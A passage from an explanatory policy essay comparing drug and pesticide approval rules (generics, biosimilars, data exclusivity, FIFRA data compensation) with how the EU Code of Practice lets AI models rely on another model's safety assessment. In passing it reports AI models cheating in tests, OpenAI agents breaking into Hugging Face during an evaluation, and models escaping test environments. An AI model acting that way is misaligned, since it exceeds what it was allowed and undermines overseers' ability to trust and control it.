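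Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which can alter its answers slightly. This is like changing a pill's formulation, and a short equivalence test could be appropriate. Further training is a bigger change, so the 505(b)(2) route is a better comparison for a retrained model than the generic route. The developer could rely on earlier results where the training made no relevant difference, but would have to test whatever it might have affected.

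Distilled models resemble biosimilars in that the follower uses a different process, cannot reproduce the original exactly and aims for similar performance. But a biosimilar's maker tries to reproduce the whole molecule, while a distiller may copy only the skills it wants. For example, a company that distils the programming ability of a leader's model has no commercial need to reproduce that model's refusals.

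If a regulator applied the biosimilar standard to Kimi K3, with a leading US model as the reference, K3's weaker hacking ability might be acceptable, but its weaker safeguards would be a meaningful difference.

A follower also cannot make up for this with the kind of laboratory evidence that the FDA now prefers for biosimilars. Chemists can compare two proteins feature by feature and often know which features affect patients, but researchers cannot yet tell from the weights of two separately trained models whether the models will behave equally safely.

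For these reasons, distilled and independently trained models are closer to new drugs with a similar effect, which need their own trials, than to generics. For example, statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that include Lipitor, all block the same enzyme but are different molecules. Bayer withdrew its statin, cerivastatin, in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage far more often than other statins did. Regulators could not have learned this from trials of the earlier statins.

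The maker of a new statin still benefits from earlier research, because it knows to check for the muscle damage that statins can cause. A follower can likewise use a leader's findings to decide which dangers to test for, but it would still need evidence about its own model's tendencies and safeguards.

### Approving changes to an existing model

Williams and colleagues apply the approach of drug regulation to companies that modify someone else's model through further training, added tools or other changes. Their idea is to hold the modified model to the original's safety benchmarks. A generic company shows bioequivalence by measuring blood levels as a substitute for studying patients' health, but the AI company would have to measure the model's safety directly. It would save money only if the benchmarks cost less than the original assessment.

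They also draw on the rules for changing a drug after approval. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer can make a minor change, such as a small adjustment to production, by notifying the regulator, but needs approval in advance for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. If AI models needed approval before release, a major modification could similarly require new approval. The size of a modification would be a poor way to tell whether it is major, since a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

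Williams and colleagues therefore suggest a narrower rule. A company would have obligations only if the original model was already regulated and the company either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to think its modification could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of computing power.

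A company covered by the rules would register the modified model and describe the changes. It would then have to show that the changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had taken measures to control the risk. It could do this, for example, by showing that the original model's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, was still valid. The company could then rely on the leader's evidence while being responsible for its own changes.

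Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the company might not know enough about the original model to make that argument. A generic manufacturer has the same problem, but the FDA has the original application and can use it to fill the gap. The company would also have to judge for itself whether its change could be dangerous, and one that wanted to avoid the rules might be too quick to decide that it couldn't.

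The proposal targets companies that start from another developer's model. A follower that trains its own base model on Claude's answers modifies only its own weights, so it would probably not be covered by these rules and would instead have to meet whatever duties apply to original developers. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers to limit dangerous modifications, and would regulate modifiers directly only if those measures proved inadequate.

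### What AI would need for a similar pathway

A drug company sells the same product for years and has to justify significant changes to it, while AI developers replace their models every few months and can alter the filters or instructions around them at any time. Even successive models from one company can differ greatly. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated 3.4 times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, far outside the ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 that the FDA allows for a drug's concentration. An approval based on equivalence would therefore have to specify the exact versions of both models and the systems around them, and would lapse after a significant change.

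AI also has no equivalent of blood concentration, a cheap measurement known to predict harm. As the Kimi models showed, neither general benchmark scores nor refusals of direct harmful requests are reliable substitutes. Testers could compare rates of misbehaviour instead, but measuring rare behaviour precisely takes many tests. Even if two models were both observed to misbehave in exactly 1% of runs, testers would need about 11,000 independent runs of each model for the 90% confidence interval of the ratio of their rates to fit within the drug limits.

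A generic drug has to meet the lower limit because too little of a drug may not work. A regulator could relax that limit for AI models, because a follower's model that misbehaves less than the leader's is no cause for concern. But the number of runs would stay about the same, since the upper limit would still apply. A match would show only that the two models behaved similarly in the tests.

The FDA holds the original company's application and has already found the reference drug safe and effective. It can rely on that finding when it reviews a generic copy, without giving the trial data to a competitor. This arrangement would suit AI well, because some safety results are too sensitive to publish. But in most countries no regulator holds a comparable file or has made a finding that a follower could rely on. The EU is a partial exception, since it requires developers of the most powerful models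 to evaluate them.

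## How EU rules let one AI model rely on another's assessment

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip some duties, including testing by outside evaluators, if it shows that its model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. This mainly helps companies that compare a new model with one of their own, because a follower rarely knows enough about a rival's closed model to make that comparison.

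### Whom the Code covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above that threshold.

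The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must do so another way. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led its drafting assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

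Even so, an efficient follower may stay below the threshold. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters active at once, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the threshold. Distillation reduces the computation a follower needs, so it can also keep a capable model outside the safety chapter, unless the Commission designates it because of its capabilities.

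Before releasing a covered model, a signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It then sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

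### What makes a reference model safe

Appendix 2 of the chapter sets out the conditions for reliance. They apply to each risk separately, so a model could meet them for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

A model can normally serve as a "safe reference model" only if its developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The AI Office only has to receive this report, whereas the FDA must itself have found a drug safe and effective before approving a generic version. A company that uses another's model as its reference is therefore relying on that developer's judgment. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate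 biological risks, and that differences in their methods make the results hard to compare.

A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference, even if it has not had the full assessment. This gap is becoming less important because a new model generally cannot score higher than its reference, so these older models can support claims only about models no more capable than those of mid-2025.

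The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes a company has this visibility into its own models and into any model for which it has everything needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. A generic drug manufacturer doesn't need comparable access to the original trial data, because the FDA already has them.

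Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable. Similarly, the FDA will not approve a copy of a drug withdrawn for safety reasons.

### What makes another model similarly safe

Once it has a reference model, the company must show that its own model is "similarly safe or safer". It first checks whether the new model could cause harm in materially different ways from the reference. The nearest equivalent in drug approval is the rule that a generic must have the same dosage form and route of administration as the original drug. A follower that released open weights while using a closed model as its reference would probably fail this check, because attackers could remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

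The company then runs short benchmarks of general ability and of skills relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Unlike a bioequivalence test, the rules set no lower limit on the new model's scores.

The Code also lacks the fixed numerical limits of a drug bioequivalence test. It requires companies to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but lets them choose the width. Suppose a follower's model solves 38 of 100 hacking tasks and the reference model solves 40. If the results are independent, a 90% confidence interval for the difference still includes an advantage of about nine percentage points for the follower's model. With 1,000 tasks and the same success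 rates, the largest advantage in the interval would be less than two points. A regulator that wanted the same rigour as the drug test would have to decide in advance how large an advantage is acceptable and require the whole interval to fall below it.

A low score may also reflect weak testing. A follower that tested its model with a much smaller token budget than the reference model had could pass by accident or on purpose. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could. The Model Report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. These checks help, but a model that qualifies no longer needs the outside evaluators, who would be best placed to notice weak testing.

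The last condition is that the company knows of no difference between the two models' capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk. A drug company can likewise change a pill's inactive ingredients if the change does no harm. This condition matters as much as the benchmark scores because models with similar capabilities can have very different safeguards. Its weakness is that it covers only known differences, and a company that tests less will know of fewer. The required safety margin should offset this only if the company treats missing information as a reason for caution.

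Small increases could also add up over a series of releases. Appendix 2 does not stop a model that qualified as similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next one, if it meets the other conditions. If each model scored 2% higher than its reference, the tenth in the series would score about 22% higher than the original. Generic drug manufacturers normally have to compare their drug with the original, not another generic, which prevents this kind of drift.

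### Which duties fall away

A company whose model qualifies is exempt from these duties:

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
| After release, give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
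| Update the Model Report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | If the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publish a summary of the company's overall safety framework, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If all the company's models are similarly safe or safer |

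The company still has to carry out its own risk assessment and tests, provide suitable safeguards, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how both models meet the conditions. An AI developer with an exempt model mainly saves the cost of outside evaluation, whereas a generic drug manufacturer can skip almost all clinical testing. The developer may also save time, but only if outside evaluators would otherwise have started after its own testers. The Code suggests giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks.

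Companies can also skip outside evaluation if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. A follower could therefore avoid it without showing that its model is similar to another, but it would have to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

A separate rule exempts a model from the Code's requirements for protecting weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because thieves could download the more capable one instead.

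### A follower that builds on an open-weight model

Suppose a follower starts from Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, and Amazon has completed the full assessment and sent the AI Office its Model Report. The follower can run any test on Ergo's weights. It may still lack information needed for a full assessment, such as details of the training data, but it knows far more than it could about a closed model.

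If the follower compresses Ergo or adapts it to a new language, the model's scores may not rise and its safeguards may stay intact, in which case the new version could qualify as similarly safe. If the follower trains Ergo to be a much better programmer, its general scores will probably rise, and it could lose the exemption for every risk. Training that weakened the model's refusals would also disqualify it for any risk that materially increased as a result. Appendix 2 is therefore much more useful to a company that wants to reuse a model than to one that wants to catch up with the leaders.

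The choice of reference models is also limited. A model released after the Code's publication can be a reference only if its developer has completed the assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable than Ergo, but it was released after the Code's publication. Moonshot has not signed the Code, so it has not committed to either step.

Many companies that modify a model do not need an exemption because the law does not treat them as the model's provider, the company responsible for meeting the Act's duties. As an indicative threshold, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation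 the original used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

This threshold is easy to apply, but it misses companies that remove a model's safeguards with only a little training. Williams and colleagues' proposal would cover those that do so knowingly.

The guidelines treat a provider's own later training differently. They count anything the provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A leader that retrains its own model therefore has to keep its assessment up to date, while another company could make the same change to the leader's open weights without becoming a provider.

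### A follower that distils a closed model

Suppose a follower trains its own base model on Claude's answers and wants to use Claude as the reference. Anthropic has signed the Code, so Claude may well meet the first condition. But the follower normally fails the visibility condition, because it has only Claude's answers and whatever Anthropic publishes, without access to the weights or the filters and monitoring around them.

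The Code does not entirely rule out this kind of reliance. It lists cases in which visibility into the other model is assumed, but a follower outside those cases could argue that a detailed system card and its own tests give it enough visibility. The follower would then need a wide safety margin to account for everything it did not know. It would also have to describe its training method and data in its Model Report, which would mean telling the AI Office about the distillation even if the distillation had broken Anthropic's terms of service.

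Comparing the two models would be difficult as well. If Claude were the reference and its filters blocked some benchmark tasks, its score would understate its ability, and the follower's model could look more capable. A model that clearly scored lower could still fail the comparison because of its safeguards, as Kimi K3 probably would if the reference were a leading US model.

Appendix 2 does not let a follower rely on a Model Report that it cannot see, even though the AI Office will hold leaders' reports, much as the FDA holds drug companies' files. Anthropic could solve this by sharing confidential information with the follower, but it has little reason to help a competitor for free.

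### When a reference loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model was less safe than its developer thought, a company that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped, including outside evaluation.

Developers replace their models so often that a follower's model could be obsolete before the company had to finish testing it. US drug law is stricter. If the FDA withdraws an original drug for safety reasons, it must also withdraw or suspend the generics that relied on that drug.

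However, the six-month period applies only to the skipped duties. If the new evidence undermines the company's case that its own model is safe, the company must update its Model Report within a reasonable time. If the company concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it.

### Who has signed and how enforcement has gone

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer covered models in the EU. GovAI notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it judges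 companies that comply in other ways.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any developer has used Appendix 2, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and the exemption removes the duty to publish a summary. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on biological risk follows similar reasoning, but doesn't show that the company claimed the EU exemption. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls the provision "a pretty broad ranging clause" that helps focus the Code on the most advanced models.

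The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, but did not name the companies.

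The best-known cases involve leading developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies on December 6 and that formal proceedings could open that month.

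The AI Office has few people to check companies' claims about their models. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

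The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes that Gao (2026) lists in *EU AI Regulation Enters "Substantive Enforcement" Phase*, a Chinese news report, do not affect Appendix 2. They postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

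## Data exclusivity: delaying reliance on the first tester's evidence

If later companies can rely on the first company's trials straight away, the first company pays for the evidence and soon faces competitors that did not. Data exclusivity delays that reliance. For a fixed period after approving a product, the regulator may not use the first company's test data to approve a copy.

### How exclusivity differs from a patent

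A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for 20 years from the date of the application, even if they discovered it independently. Data exclusivity blocks only the abbreviated route to approval. A rival that runs its own trials can file a full application for the same molecule at any time, if no patent prevents it. Lietzan points out that the rival can also pay the first company for permission to use its data.

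A court may find a patent invalid years after a company obtained it. Data exclusivity is more predictable, because it starts automatically at approval and the regulator enforces it by turning applications away. Patents and exclusivity run at the same time, so exclusivity adds protection only when it outlasts the patents or when a rival finds a way around them. The economist Grabowski (2008), in *Emerging Health Care Competition and Consumer Issues*, therefore calls exclusivity an "insurance policy" for investors.

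Patents usually last longer than data exclusivity. *Emerging Health Care Issues* (2009), a US Federal Trade Commission report on exclusivity for biologics, found that generics of ordinary drugs arrived on average 11 to 13 years after the original's approval, mainly because of patents. The five-year exclusivity period for such drugs had normally run out long before then.

### Current periods in the United States and the EU

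| Product | Period after approval | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| US: new chemical drug | 5 years, or 4 if the applicant challenges a patent | Submitting an application that relies on the first company's data |
| US: other drug approvals that needed new clinical studies, such as a new use | 3 years | Approving an application that relies on those studies |
| US: biologic | 12 years | Approving a biosimilar |
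| EU: new medicine, existing rules | 8 years, then 2 more, plus 1 for a new use | Relying on the data for 8 years, then selling a generic or biosimilar |
| EU: new medicine, reformed rules | 8 years, then 1 more, plus up to 2 if the company meets certain conditions | The same |

The five-year US period lasts longer in practice, because a generic company cannot submit its application until the period ends and must then wait for the FDA's review. The United States also gives drugs for rare diseases seven years of stronger protection. During that time the FDA generally may not approve a rival's version of the same drug for the same disease, even if the rival has run its own trials.

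The European Parliament gave final approval to the EU reform on November 25, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The reform cuts the guaranteed period from ten years to nine and keeps the maximum at eleven. The Council of the EU's *The pharma package* explains that a company can earn one extra year if its medicine addresses an unmet medical need or meets other conditions, such as being compared with existing treatments in trials. It can earn another by finding a further use for the medicine. The European Commission originally proposed six years of data protection, while drug companies wanted a longer baseline, according to Health Policy Watch's *EU Clinches Pharma Reform*.

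The law firm HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026) states that the new regulation takes effect 24 months after it enters into force and that member states have the same time to put the accompanying directive into national law. The existing periods will therefore apply until at least late 2028.

### What TRIPS requires

Article 39.3 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires member governments to protect certain undisclosed test data against "unfair commercial use". The rule covers data that took considerable effort to produce and that a government requires before a company can sell a medicine or farm chemical containing a new chemical entity. Governments must also keep the data secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

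The TRIPS article does not mention reliance or set a number of years, but the US government and the European Commission have argued that it requires a period of exclusivity. Critics reply that a regulator is not making commercial use of its files when it consults them to approve a generic. The negotiating history supports the critics. A 1990 draft would have barred reliance for a reasonable time, generally at least five years, but the negotiators left this out of the final text. The United States and Europe have since asked trading partners to accept explicit exclusivity periods, which would hardly be necessary if TRIPS already required them.

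Article 39.3 does not cover AI safety tests, so governments remain free to decide how much protection such results deserve.

### Whether exclusivity is an unearned privilege

Lietzan calls it a myth that data exclusivity is a benefit the government grants to the first company, though many accounts describe it that way. During the exclusivity period, she argues, every company that wants to sell the molecule must submit a full application with its own clinical data. When the period ends, the law gives later companies a much cheaper route to approval. In her view, this route is the special treatment, since the first company never receives it.

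Lietzan still supports the shortcut because she sees a compelling public-health need for it, since generics lower prices. She asks how long a delay would best serve both patients who need cheaper copies now and future patients who need new drugs.

Her argument is a good answer to the charge that exclusivity gives the first company something it did not earn, but it does not show that making later companies wait is harmless. Although generic companies are formally free to run new trials, doing so would cost them hundreds of times as much as an abbreviated application. In practice they wait, and patients and insurers pay the original drug's price in the meantime.

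Critics worry mainly about access to medicines, particularly in poorer countries whose trade agreements require exclusivity. Lietzan quotes the law professor Brook Baker, who wrote that "[d]eath by patent is being reinforced by death by registration". The 12-year US term for biologics has also drawn opposition. In 2011 Representative Henry Waxman, who gave his name to the 1984 generics law, urged President Obama to keep that term out of a Pacific trade agreement and said it should be seven years. More than three dozen members of Congress had asked for it to be included.

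A House committee objected in 1984 that repeating the trials puts patients in an experiment whose result the regulator already knows. The FDA has said that if it could never rely on earlier findings, companies would also divert money from new research, drugs would cost more, the agency would have more to review, and approvals would slow without any gain in safety.

### Whether exclusivity could replace drug patents

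Syed thinks it could, if lawmakers revised it. He argues that finding a promising compound and proving that it works are different enough to need different rules.

In the search for compounds, only about one candidate in a thousand reaches clinical trials, but each attempt is fairly cheap. Syed thinks that many researchers should explore freely at this stage, even if some duplicate each other's work, and that patents would mostly get in their way. Trials cost much more but succeed more often, with roughly one drug in five to ten winning approval. Duplicating them is very wasteful, so he wants a mechanism that stops the race before trials start.

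Patents protect the trial results only indirectly, by protecting the compound. Companies usually have to file for a patent early, and the trials then use up years of its term. Data exclusivity starts at approval, so a drug that needs long trials gets as much protection as one that needs short ones. Syed expects that replacing patents with exclusivity would also reduce waste on minor changes that companies patent to extend their protection, and on new drugs that do much the same as existing ones.

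Today's data exclusivity would need substantial changes to serve this purpose. It lasts five years for most new US drugs, less than half the time they now have before generics arrive. It also begins only at approval and lets rivals run the same trials, so it does not stop the race that concerns Syed.

### How long a biologic needs to recover its costs

In a 2008 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Grabowski of Duke University calculated that a typical biologic takes 12.9 to 16.2 years after launch to repay its investors. Drug companies used the estimate to argue for 12 to 14 years of exclusivity, but the FTC concluded that a period of that length was unnecessary.

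Grabowski starts with an average of about $169 million in research spending on each candidate drug, spread over 13 years. He adds a cost of capital of 11.5% a year, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere, and this brings the total to $375 million by the time of approval. Only 30.2% of candidates succeed, so revenue from the approved drugs must also cover spending on the failures. Dividing $375 million by 0.302 gives $1.24 billion for each approved drug. Preparing for launch adds about $70 million.

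Sales rise from $128 million in the first year to $713 million in the ninth, and later fall by 3.5% a year. From the third year, half of sales revenue is operating profit, from which the company also pays for further research on the drug. Later profits are discounted because investors have waited longer for them. In year ten, for example, the company earns $357 million, worth $127 million at the launch date. The discounted profits total $1.31 billion late in the thirteenth year. With a cost of capital of 12.5%, reaching that total takes 16.2 years.

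Another economist, Alex Brill, used the same model but set the cost of capital at 10% and the profit margin at 60%, and got nine years. Either change alone shortens the period from 12.9 years to roughly ten and a half, based on the FTC's published figures.

Earlier research supported both men's rates. It had put biotechnology companies' cost of capital at 12.5% in 1994, 12% in 2000 and 10% in 2004. Grabowski used the average and the highest of these figures, while Brill's rate matches the most recent. Grabowski objected that Brill based his margin on six of the most successful companies and gave too much weight to the top two.

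None of these figures accounts for biosimilars. When the calculation includes them, the result also depends on how far the original's price falls and whether lower prices lead more patients to use the drug. This table assumes that biosimilars arrive after seven years and eventually take 35% of the market.

| Profit margin and cost of capital | No biosimilars | Price falls 40%, total use unchanged | FTC's reworking |
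|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 11.5% | 12.9 years | Never repays | 34 years |
| 50%, 12.5% | 16.2 years | Never repays | Never repays |
| 60%, 10% | 9 years | 14 years | 10 years |

The FTC argued that a 40% fall in price was inconsistent with the other assumptions. It used the standard model of competition, in which the new price is the old price multiplied by (1 − m)/(1 − sm), where m is the original profit margin and s is the share of the market that the original drug keeps. With a margin of 50% and a share of 65%, the price falls by 26%. The FTC also assumed that lower prices would increase use. Grabowski (2009) disputed this in *Emerging Health Care Issues*, citing research that found total use of a drug barely grew after generics arrived, partly because the original company stopped promoting it.

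The FTC considered the whole method too fragile to endorse even its own reworked figures, because small changes in the assumptions moved the answer from ten years to never. The research costs came from only 17 drugs, 13 of them from one company. If the cost of capital was at least 13.7%, a rate within the range Grabowski later called plausible, the method implied that a typical biologic would not repay its investors even if no biosimilar ever arrived. But companies were investing in biologics, which suggests that at least one input was wrong.

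Grabowski replied that any long investment is sensitive to the rate of return. An investment of $100 grows to $1,083 over 25 years at 10% a year, and to $1,359 at 11%. He is right about the arithmetic, but a legislator still cannot use the model to choose a reliable number of years.

The FTC's more fundamental objection was that a company does not need exclusivity to last until it breaks even, because it keeps earning money after biosimilars arrive. The agency expected original biologics to keep 70% to 90% of their market and biosimilars to cost only 10% to 30% less. Grabowski pointed to Germany, where biosimilars of the anaemia drug epoetin alfa had taken more than half of that drug's market by the end of 2008. The FTC also saw no evidence that patents protected biologics poorly, though it thought exclusivity might be justified for molecules that companies could not patent.

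Congress chose a 12-year exclusivity period in 2010. Later experience gives some support to the FTC's view of patents. AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira faced no biosimilar on the US market until 2023, 20 years after its approval, because its patents lasted well beyond that period.

### An exclusivity period for AI safety results

Nobody appears to have proposed data exclusivity for AI safety tests, so this section extends the drug rules to them. A regulator would require safety evidence before release and keep the leader's results on file. A follower whose model passes an equivalence test could rely on those results only after an exclusivity period had ended.

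In the earlier invented example, testing costs the leader $100 million in total if the follower is a copier and $160 million if the follower works independently. Each extra month without the follower is worth $30 million to the leader, so the leader needs about 3.3 extra months to recover $100 million and about 5.3 to recover $160 million.

These months are in addition to the four that the leader already has between its own release and the follower's arrival. Drug exclusivity runs from approval. If AI exclusivity similarly ran from the leader's release, it would have to last about 7.3 months against the copier and 9.3 against the independent follower, of the ten months that the leader's model is on sale before it becomes obsolete.

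The follower can also run its own tests instead of waiting. These would cost $60 million and delay its release by two months, at $20 million a month in lost sales. The total is $100 million, the same as the cost of waiting five months, so the follower would wait an extra 3.3 months but not an extra 5.3. If the extra wait were 5.3 months, it would test its own model and arrive after two months, and the leader would recover only $60 million of its $160 million. This might be better for public safety, since the follower's model would have had its own full set of tests.

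Even the shorter period can fail if the leader has published its test methods. The follower then pays only $24 million to run the tests, and the two months' delay brings its total cost to $64 million, the same as waiting 3.2 months. This is just less than the 3.3 months the leader needs, so the follower would test instead of waiting.

The cost of capital, which dominated the dispute over biologics, hardly matters over such short periods. At 12.5% a year, a five-month delay reduces the value of a payment by about 5%. The result depends mainly on how much income the leader loses to the follower. If the follower's arrival cost the leader only $10 million a month, testing would cost the leader $140 million in the copier case, because each month of delay would mean $40 million in lost sales. The leader would need 14 months of exclusivity to recover that sum, which is longer than the model's commercial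 life. As the FTC argued about biologics, exclusivity is worth little to a company that would keep most of its customers without it.

### Objections to exclusivity for AI safety results

Exclusivity has no effect unless the law requires testing before release, because a follower that can release an untested model does not need the leader's evidence. Where the law requires tests, the leader has to run them with or without exclusivity. The extra income from exclusivity makes developing a new model more attractive, but gives the leader no reason to test it thoroughly.

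A regulator could change this by tying the length of the period to the quality of the tests, much as the EU will give an extra year for comparative trials. For example, an AI developer might earn extra weeks by letting outside evaluators examine its model. The regulator would then need enough expertise to tell a demanding test from an expensive but uninformative one.

Few followers would qualify to rely on the leader's results anyway, because most of their models differ too much from the leader's. The visibility condition in the EU's Code of Practice already gives makers of closed models nearly permanent exclusivity. A fixed exclusivity period would help followers only if the AI Office could use the leader's file on their behalf after it ended.

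Exclusivity could also reward secrecy about hazards. If the leader in the example publishes its test methods, testing becomes cheaper for the follower than waiting, and the leader loses some of its time alone on the market. The leader would have a similar reason not to disclose a new jailbreak, even though other developers may need to fix the same weakness immediately. A rule modelled on TRIPS would make this worse, because Article 39.3 protects only undisclosed data. The FTC gave a related warning about biologics, that long exclusivity might lead companies to keep inventions secret instead of patenting them, which requires publication.

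The law could limit exclusivity to favourable results and require developers to report dangerous findings immediately. But the leading developer would then earn nothing from new methods and newly discovered dangers, which are the results most useful to other developers. Exclusivity would reward it only for evidence that its own model is safe, which seldom applies to other models.

Exclusivity over safety results would give the leader no claim against a follower that distilled its model but paid for its own tests, so copying of capabilities would continue as before. In Syed's account of medicines, by contrast, trials make up most of the cost of a drug, so protecting trial data can support the whole investment. For a leading AI developer, tests may cost only about 1% as much as training, so an exclusivity period just long enough to recover the cost of testing would recover very little of the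 total. Extending the period to recover the cost of training would delay competitors far longer than the cost of testing could justify.

While a follower waits, customers have less choice and probably pay more. If the follower's model has already passed the equivalence test, the delay adds nothing to safety and serves only to move money to the leader. A direct payment from the follower could do that without keeping the model off the market.

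## Making followers pay for the tests they rely on

Since 1972, US pesticide law has let a company rely on a competitor's safety tests if it offers to pay for them. Coil (1986), in *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, describes the rule as a compromise. Large manufacturers wanted the sole right to use their own data, arguing that nobody would fund research that competitors could use to sell the same product. The Senate Commerce Committee wanted later applicants to use the data for free, because repeating the tests would waste money and keep small companies out of the market.

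### How the pesticide law works

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) bans the sale of any pesticide that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not registered. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, the first company to register a new active ingredient submits its test results. For ten years after registration, the EPA may not use those results to support a competitor's application without the company's written permission. The company can earn up to three more years by registering the pesticide for minor uses, such as small crops.

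After that, a competitor can rely on the data without permission, but it must offer to pay if the data are less than 15 years old. The 15 years start when the company submits the data, while exclusive use starts when the EPA registers the pesticide. If a company submits its data in January 2010 and the EPA registers the pesticide in January 2012, exclusive use lasts until January 2022. Competitors must then offer to pay until January 2025, after which they can use the data for free. Coil describes the paid period as the five years after exclusivity, but it lasts that long only if the EPA registers the pesticide as soon as it receives the data. For data that never had exclusivity, such as later studies that the EPA requires to keep a pesticide on the market, competitors must offer to pay throughout the 15 years.

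If the two companies have not agreed on a sum, or on a way to reach one, within 90 days of the offer, either can ask for an arbitrator. They split the arbitrator's fee equally. The arbitrator's decision is final, and a court can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The EPA does not delay the competitor's registration in the meantime, but it must refuse or cancel the registration if the competitor won't take part in the arbitration or won't pay. A data owner that won't take part loses its right to payment.

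FIFRA also lets competitors read the test data for free, but they must offer to pay before using the data to support their own applications. The EPA generally has to publish the data within 30 days of registering a pesticide, with exceptions for some confidential information. Exclusivity gives leading developers a reason to keep new dangers secret, and an AI law could avoid this problem by using the same arrangement as FIFRA.

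### Challenges in the Supreme Court

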